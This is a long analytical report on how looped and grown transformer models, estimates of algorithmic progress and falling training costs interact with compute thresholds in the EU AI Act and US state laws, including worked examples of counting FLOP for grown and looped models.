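No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment, and Liang and colleagues cite the exponent result without testing it. The closest outside checks concern fixed loops. Xiong and colleagues fitted a single law to 230 combinations of model size, amount of text and loop count, matching the loss to within about 0.006. Their law has the same exponents for every loop count, so under it looping can change only the constant. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that weight sharing alone doesn't improve the exponent, but the law doesn't cover growth.

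Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained looped models of up to 1 billion parameters. Models that made two passes and trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less compute to reach a given quality than unlooped models trained on 160. This comparison holds model size fixed, and the unlooped model is trained well past its compute-optimal amount of text. When they doubled the number of separate layers in a 300-million-parameter model, it beat looped models with small adapters for each pass, at similar compute. Normalizing the state and re-injecting the input also improved looping, which partly supports the boundary operator, but only in looped models.

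Adding a loop to a finished model has been less successful. In *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters continued its pretraining with an added loop. After 5 billion tokens it was ahead of an unlooped twin trained on the same text but still behind one trained on 1.25 times as much, which takes about the same compute by a count of layers. UpLoop adds its loop before the halfway point, so the later start may be to blame. (A second method called UpLoop, described in *UpLoop* (2026), adds loops while fine-tuning a finished model and offers no evidence about pretraining costs.)

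The main theoretical objection predates the exponent result. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general features of transformers fix the exponents, and that architecture and data change only the coefficients. One such feature is that transformers average over their layers, which makes the loss due to limited depth fall in inverse proportion to depth. Growth and the boundary operator might alter that averaging, and Liu and Gore accept that a different kind of model could have better exponents. But if they are right about current transformers, the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 should level off at larger budgets.

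## How fast is training getting cheaper, and how much do these methods add?

Model growth saved up to about a third of the compute in the larger controlled tests. A developer gets that saving once, when it adopts the method, whereas better architectures, optimizers and data have been lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance year after year. Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from data. Their estimates of the yearly reduction range from 1.6-fold to 16-fold or more, partly because the studies measure different things.

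### Estimating a rate from old models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on a few standard collections of text. They took the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted and added the date:

L = A / (N · e^(aY))^α + B / (D · e^(bY))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods increase the value of each parameter and each token. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add. If methods doubled the value of a parameter every 24 months and of a token every 12, they would double the value of compute every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

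The actual fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which later writers usually round to 3. Compute and methods improved together over the period, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. Extending the rate over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

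Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the capability gained from more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share a recipe and differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

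The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. A rise in b of 0.3 means a 4.5-fold fall in compute if k is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, and a 12-fold fall if k is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1. Each family has only four models, and the researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value.

### Catching up with an existing capability

A simpler method is to fix a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through them. Anson Ho's Epoch AI review of the estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists a 2025 analysis of this kind by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On Scher's median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of his lines gives about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

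A trend line fitted to only a few models can be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given performance would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and used 3% of the compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, much as some growth papers leave out the base model. Distillation works only once a more capable model exists, so it helps developers catch up much more than it speeds up progress at the frontier.

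Reasoning models raise a different objection, because they shift some of the compute from training to use. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and the review estimates that for early reasoning models this was worth a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. Suppose that a reasoning model takes 10²³ FLOP to train instead of 10²⁴, uses 100 billion parameters per token, and writes 10,000 extra tokens per answer. Each answer then takes an extra 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so 450 million answers use up the compute saved in training. A service with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number within days, but someone who needs only a few thousand answers would keep nearly all of the saving.

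### Old changes that pay off at larger scale

All these methods are designed to detect a steady improvement over time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual changes behind it. They trained small models with and without modern components such as newer activation functions, position encodings, normalization and optimizers. Most of these components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain was far short of thousands-fold.

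The researchers found a much larger gain from switching from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. This gain grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other large gain came from Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text, which matters more in larger runs.

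Extending the curves to a typical budget for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 |
| All other changes counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The total corresponds to 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of it.

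If this is right, much of the measured progress came from larger budgets rather than new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical field that adopts transformers in 2018 and discovers nothing afterwards. As its models grow, their advantage over LSTMs would also grow, and this would be counted as annual progress in a statistical fit. The measured rate also depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers grows 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with dense transformers.

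The figure of 352 is uncertain, though, because the largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and the calculation extends the LSTM curve across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. The two scale-dependent changes still make up most of the total if the gap between the two scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, but the total could be far off. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data, which the experiments didn't test, may explain part of that difference.

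### How much comes from data?

Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

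Both switches together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is less than the 44-fold that multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give. The shortfall is surprising because Patel and Han also found that a model's score was close to the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect. The multipliers are noisy, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

Patel and Han say their rate is below 3 partly because their runs were too small to benefit from changes that help mainly at scale, and because they held the tokenizer fixed. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity for mediocre text and need more text than a strict filter leaves.

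| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability at the frontier | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest route to a known benchmark score | 16× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Architecture and training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | None given |
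| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The ranges aren't directly comparable. The first is a later recalculation with updated data, Scher's goes with his overall guess of 20, and the last covers only one standard deviation of measurement error. Ho's best guess for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits the evidence is poor, and developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining. For pretraining alone, 1.6- to 3-fold a year seems safer. The higher figures apply to a developer who wants to match a known benchmark score and can learn from the models that reached it first.

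### Compute, price and spending

Algorithmic progress, the price of computation and the size of training runs together determine what a run costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, citing Epoch AI, reports that a dollar buys about 30% more operations each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, spending per run would grow about 3.2-fold a year (4.1 divided by 1.3).

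If compute needs fall threefold a year and all three rates hold, the costs move apart quickly. The table starts both at 100.

| Years from now | Compute for today's capability | Its cost | Compute for the newest model | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 26 | 410 | 315 |
| 2 | 11 | 6.6 | 1,681 | 995 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 6,892 | 3,137 |

After three years, training a model with today's capability costs a sixtieth as much as it does now, while training the newest model costs 31 times as much as it does now. Both changes follow from the same improvements, because a company can use a better method either to match last year's model for less money or to train a better model for the same money. Followers match earlier models for less, while companies competing to have the best model train better ones and increase their spending because each dollar now achieves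 more.

These rates may not hold. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that recent progress at the frontier has depended more on data and methods.

It is also easy to count the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may have done this when he guessed that compute efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them lowers their utilization from 60% to 40% of rated speed. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an estimate of compute growth based on the number of chips and a constant utilization already includes that gain.

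### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), reported beating GPT-2's score on the Core benchmarks after 3.04 hours of training on eight Nvidia H100s, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

This is a fall in dollars, so it combines algorithmic progress with cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough split:

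| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better architecture and training methods | 5 |
| Software that uses the chips more fully | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the second and fourth factors reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's rate. The agreement is weak support, because the split between the factors is a guess by someone who claims no expertise. Some of the gain from data may also be specific to the test. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, whereas Karpathy's model was trained on educational pages, which suit benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

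In a related contest, participants use the same hardware, eight H100s, to train a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as they can. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the starting point as 45 minutes in early 2024. The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed roughly there until July, and reached 2 minutes 20 seconds three months later. None of this 19-fold improvement came from cheaper chips, though some came from using the chips better. Most of the improvement came in the first year, when the standard recipe still had obvious weaknesses.

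METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, warns against drawing strong conclusions from the contest. The record contains only the ideas that worked, and changes that help a model this small may matter little in one with more than 100 billion parameters.

### One-time multipliers

Annual rates combine many separate improvements, and model growth is one of them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, growth gave a multiplier of 1.55, including the effects of the boundary operator and extra depth. That equals about five months of progress at threefold a year, or nearly a year at Patel and Han's rate, but a developer can adopt growth only once. If compute needs fall threefold a year for five years, the total reduction is 243-fold without growth and 377-fold with it. Applying the 1.55 multiplier every year would wrongly give almost 2,200-fold.

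Model growth would add a small gain every year if it really improves the scaling exponent. With the fitted exponents and budgets that rise 4.1-fold a year, its multiplier would rise by about 6% a year. Like the transformer's widening lead over the LSTM, this extra gain would come from larger budgets and would stop if budgets stopped rising.

A developer also cannot multiply the gain from growth by the gains from other methods. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold from changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold. Two methods may fix the same weakness, so the second has less left to improve. The gains from growth and the boundary operator combined almost fully, but this result covers only one pair of methods.

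Chen and colleagues cite studies in which Muon, with well-chosen settings, is 40% more compute-efficient than AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs give a gain of about 2-fold. Multiplying these two gains (1.4 and 2) by 1.55 gives a combined gain of 4.3-fold. If the actual gain fell short of that product on a logarithmic scale by as much as Gundlach and colleagues' combination did, it would be about 2.7-fold.

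A developer who already uses a good optimizer, filtered data and a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to test growth or looping against that setup, as *SMELT* did for looping in mixture-of-experts models.

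## How do laws count training compute, and how would a grown or looped model be counted?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. To check whether a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to calculate the total compute used over months of training. Growth and looping complicate that calculation, because a grown model starts with weights that already took compute to train, and a looped model performs more operations than you would expect from its parameter count. The European Union has published detailed counting rules, but they don't mention either method by name.

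### Two thresholds in the European Union

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if the computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act then classes it as a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

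The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission chose 10²³ as typical for models with about a billion parameters, but the amount of training text matters as much as the size. One of its examples has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

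Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because they may learn this before training starts, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run.

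A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promised safeguards don't count as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also inspect models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not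 published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set covered how companies count compute.

The 10²⁵ threshold has not changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, which includes the amendments of 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵. Those amendments mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April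 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

### Thresholds in the United States

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

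California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. As enacted, it reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or specify whether the original run counts if another company carried it out.

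New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 have their own definitions, so a developer can't assume that a compute total calculated for the EU or California is valid under either law.

### What goes into the total

Researchers have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler recommend that laws do the same. They argue that scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pretraining compute and so give no basis for adding the rest. Fine-tuning also usually takes only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, though it took 14% in the largest case they mention among ordinary models. Because developers fine-tune models repeatedly, a regulator that counted fine-tuning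 would have to keep revising the total.

The EU chose the broader count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, includes activities intended to make the model more capable before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Its guidelines then settle several cases:

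| Compute used for | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the new model starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
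| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The recital's list doesn't mention reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts. The compute for its weight updates clearly counts, because the guidelines include all compute that contributes directly to updating parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, even when the developer discards most of them, but this is an interpretation based on the attempts' similarity to private synthetic data.

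The guidelines count compute more narrowly for the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. For models without systemic risk, they include only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but not the lower one.

If a developer grows a small model into a larger one, the small model's training compute counts towards the larger model's total, but if it distils a large model into a smaller one, the large model's training compute doesn't count, even though it may be many times greater. The developer may still have to count the operations that the large model used to generate private training text for the smaller one.

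Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding on developers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

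### A model grown by one developer

The guidelines' rule on existing weights, which covers "integrating pre-existing model weights, for example through weight initialisation", comes closest to addressing model growth. Growth operators do this, so the rule very probably applies, though no authority has confirmed it. The compute used to train the base model still counts, even if the developer regards it as sunk.

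Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, grows it to 100 billion parameters, and trains the result on another 12 trillion. By the formula C = 6ND, the totals are:

| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| After growth | 100 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | 1.08 × 10²⁵ |

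Neither run crosses 10²⁵ FLOP alone, but together they do. If the developer counted only the final pretraining run, as researchers usually do, the model would stay below the threshold. The 30% margin also matters here, because an estimate of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be accurate enough under the guidelines but would put the model below the threshold.

Including the base model matters here because it used a third of the total compute, compared with only about 1% in the largest stacking tests.

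The training compute of a grown model has to be calculated for each stage and then added up. Using the final size for all the tokens would treat the model as if it had been large from the start. For FLM-101B, which grew from 16 billion parameters to 101 billion, that would give about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.2 × 10²² and wrongly place the model above the EU's lower threshold.

It is less clear how many models the developer has. According to the European Commission, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and anything the same company later does to it belongs to the same model. Read literally, this means that models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each grown from the one before, would count as a single model with one continuing set of duties. The Commission probably had fine-tuning and compression in mind, and it doesn't say in its guidelines when a change of size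 creates a new model. The narrower count for the 10²³ threshold is unclear in a similar way. Training the base model updated the parameters of a smaller network, and those updates may or may not count as updates "in the model" that the company finally sells.

### A model grown by someone else

Suppose one company publishes the 30-billion-parameter model and another grows it. Under the guidelines, the second company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, says this test applies only to later modifiers, not to the original developer. A contractor working on the original developer's behalf doesn't count as a separate modifier.

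In the example, the second company uses 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the original amount, and so becomes a provider. The test is much easier to meet by growing a model than by fine-tuning it. The Commission explains its relative threshold by saying that a given modification takes more compute on a larger model, which assumes that the model stays the same size. If growth multiplies the parameters by g, each new token takes g times as much compute as before, and the company crosses the one-third line once

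D₂ > D₁ / (3g)

where D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the base model and D₂ the number used after growth. With fine-tuning, g is 1, and it takes a third as much text as the original run. With fourfold growth, it takes only a twelfth.

It is harder to say whether the grown model also has systemic risk. If the original model had that status, the guidelines presume that the new one has it too. In this example it didn't, so the answer depends on whether the second company has to add the first company's compute to its own. The rule on existing weights makes no exception for weights that someone else trained. If the rule applies here, the total is again 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the model is presumed to have systemic risk. No authority has confirmed this reading, and the recital that limits a modifier's duties to the modification gives some support to the opposite one.

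The two rules also leave a gap. If the published model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the second company doesn't normally become a provider, because its modification used just under a third of the original compute, and the first company's model remains below 10²⁵. On this reading, no one has to notify the Commission about the larger model, although the Commission could treat the one-third test as only indicative and decide otherwise. The guidelines also don't specify which model counts as the original when several companies modify it in turn.

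A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original model took. The guidelines then replace the one-third test with a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. Upstage, for example, grew its 10.7-billion-parameter model SOLAR from Mistral 7B, and Mistral AI never published the amount of training text. If Upstage did the same today and couldn't estimate the original's compute, it would become a provider after further training on about 520 billion tokens. The guidelines have no such substitute for the cumulative total, so a company that has to add an unknown base model's compute to its own must estimate it.

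The main alternative to a relative test is a fixed threshold. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example would have been far below that threshold.

### A looped model

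The risk in counting a looped model's training compute is mistakenly using the number of stored parameters as N in C = 6ND. It is clear who trained the model and which runs to add.

The four-loop design that Schwethelm and colleagues tested has four layers that run once and four that run four times. With 12d² weights per layer, where d is the width, and another 2d² in the matrix that feeds the input back in on every loop, it stores and executes these amounts in units of d²:

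| Part of the model | Stored | Times run | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing layers | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| Repeated block and input matrix | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Total | 98 | | 248 |

The model executes about 2.5 times as many parameters as it stores. If d² were 1 billion, it would store 98 billion parameters and execute 248 billion. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (248 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a developer who used the stored parameters would report 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That error is far outside the 30% margin and would wrongly place the model below the threshold.

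Article 51 refers to the computation used for training, and SB 53 to operations, so neither text supports counting each stored parameter only once. The European Commission gives the shortcut formula, with N defined as "the total number of model parameters", but says it works for "some dense large language models". It doesn't say that looped models are an exception, and a looped model can be dense and large, so a developer who looked only at the formula could easily apply it to one.

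The definition of "large" is also faulty. A footnote defines a model as large if its parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once. For passages of 100,000 tokens, that is about 8,300 parameters, which every language model exceeds. The footnote seems to use parameter count where it should use width. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite for the formula, compares one-twelfth of the token count with the model's width to show when attention adds too much computation for the shortcut to leave out.

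The guidelines' more general method avoids both errors. It multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which a developer can add up layer by layer, counting each loop. The method also works when the backward pass runs through only some of the loops. If the example model trained only its last two loops, each weight in the repeated block would take 2 operations in each of the four loops of the forward pass and 4 in each of the two loops of the backward pass, or 16 instead of 24. Total training compute would fall to 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still above the threshold. If the number of loops changes during training, the developer has to add up the operations for each stage.

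The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds used × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. A chip is busy for as long when it applies one set of weights four times as when it applies four different sets once each, so an estimate based on chip time includes all the work even if the model shares weights. With the peak speed and 50% utilization that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, the 1.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 8.4 million chip-hours. A cloud company could check that number against its own records without knowing how the model works.

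The hardware method requires an accurate utilization figure. Many developers calculate utilization by dividing 6ND by the number of operations the chips could have performed at peak speed. If N is the stored parameter count, a run that achieved 50% utilization appears to have achieved 20%, and the hardware method gives the same wrong total of 5.9 × 10²⁴. Utilization therefore has to come from measurements on the chips or from a count of executed operations.

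Chip measurements can instead give a count that is slightly too high. Checkpointing that repeats the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per executed parameter from 6 to 8, and the chips' counters would record all 8. The guidelines let developers leave out the repeated operations, so a developer close to the threshold has a reason to subtract them.

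## What does cheaper training do to a fixed compute threshold?

The thresholds in European and Californian law are fixed numbers, but the compute that a given capability requires keeps falling. Critics argue in three steps that a fixed threshold must therefore stop working:

1. Lawmakers want to regulate models with dangerous capabilities. They can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they use training compute as a stand-in.
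2. Better training methods lower the compute that a given capability takes.
3. After some years, developers can train equally capable models with less compute than the threshold, and the duties no longer apply to them.

Few people dispute that methods improve, though estimates of the rate differ widely. The main disagreements are over whether compute is a good stand-in for capability or risk, and over what the law is trying to do. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that regulators cannot infer much about capability or risk from compute. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency weakens the link between compute and risk, but still defend thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them as a way to identify the most advanced models, whatever those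 models can do at the time. On that view, the law does not target a fixed capability, so the third step matters much less.

### How quickly a capability slips below the line

If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ / g^t

If training a model to a given capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same capability will take 10²⁵ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after two years. The table repeats the calculation for a low estimate of progress in pretraining (1.6-fold a year) and a median estimate of how fast developers catch up with a known benchmark score (16-fold a year).

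| Years from now | 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |

After two years, the lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 100. A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability would not know whether to set it at 4 × 10²⁴ or 4 × 10²² FLOP. The compute needed for that capability would fall below 10²³ FLOP, the EU's much lower line for general-purpose models, after almost ten years at the slowest rate, a little over four years at the middle rate and 20 months at the fastest.

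A one-time improvement with a compute multiplier of κ has the same effect as ln κ / ln g years of ordinary progress, where g is the yearly improvement factor. If g is 3, the multiplier of 1.55 for model growth equals about five months of progress, and the 2.7 that Chen and colleagues projected for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP equals about eleven. The two-year figure would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 7.2 × 10²³ with the first multiplier, or to 4.1 × 10²³ with the second.

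Five months matters mainly to a developer already close to the threshold. A company planning a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use model growth with a multiplier of 1.55, reach the same loss with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and stay below the EU threshold. The base model's compute counts towards the total, but the total is still lower.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute also gets a less capable model, provided the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. They class efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention. For the company in the example, that distinction concerns only its motive, because the duties don't apply to its model in either case.

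### More developers reach a capability, and the largest go further

Most companies competing at the frontier would spend the saving on a better model instead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, build their analysis on this choice. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

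where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a. Improvements to either have two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so every developer can go further, including the largest.

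Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on a training run, and a new capability initially costs $100 million to train. If the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 30% more operations each year, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year. The $10 million developer reaches the capability after 1.7 years and the $1 million developer after 3.4. When the $10 million developer reaches it, the $100 million developer can afford a training run that would have cost $1 billion at the start.

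If budgets stay constant, the $10 million developer remains 1.7 years behind. But the leaders have been raising their budgets. If the largest developer increases its spending 3.2-fold a year and the others don't, the $10 million developer will need another 3.4 years to match a capability that the largest reaches two years from now. Cheaper training therefore brings older capabilities to smaller developers while preserving the leaders' advantage.

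Past prices fit the access effect well. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) extends the trend and predicts that by 2029 a model matching the best of 2024 will cost about as much to train as a family car. That looks somewhat optimistic. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and if the cost of matching its performance fell 3.9-fold a year, it would still be about $110,000 after five years, though a great many organisations could afford that.

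Several things weaken one effect or the other. Where performance has a ceiling, the leaders eventually stop improving and the rest catch up, as happened long ago with software that reads handwritten digits. Secrecy slows the access effect. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4, so smaller developers have to rediscover the improvements or wait for them to leak.

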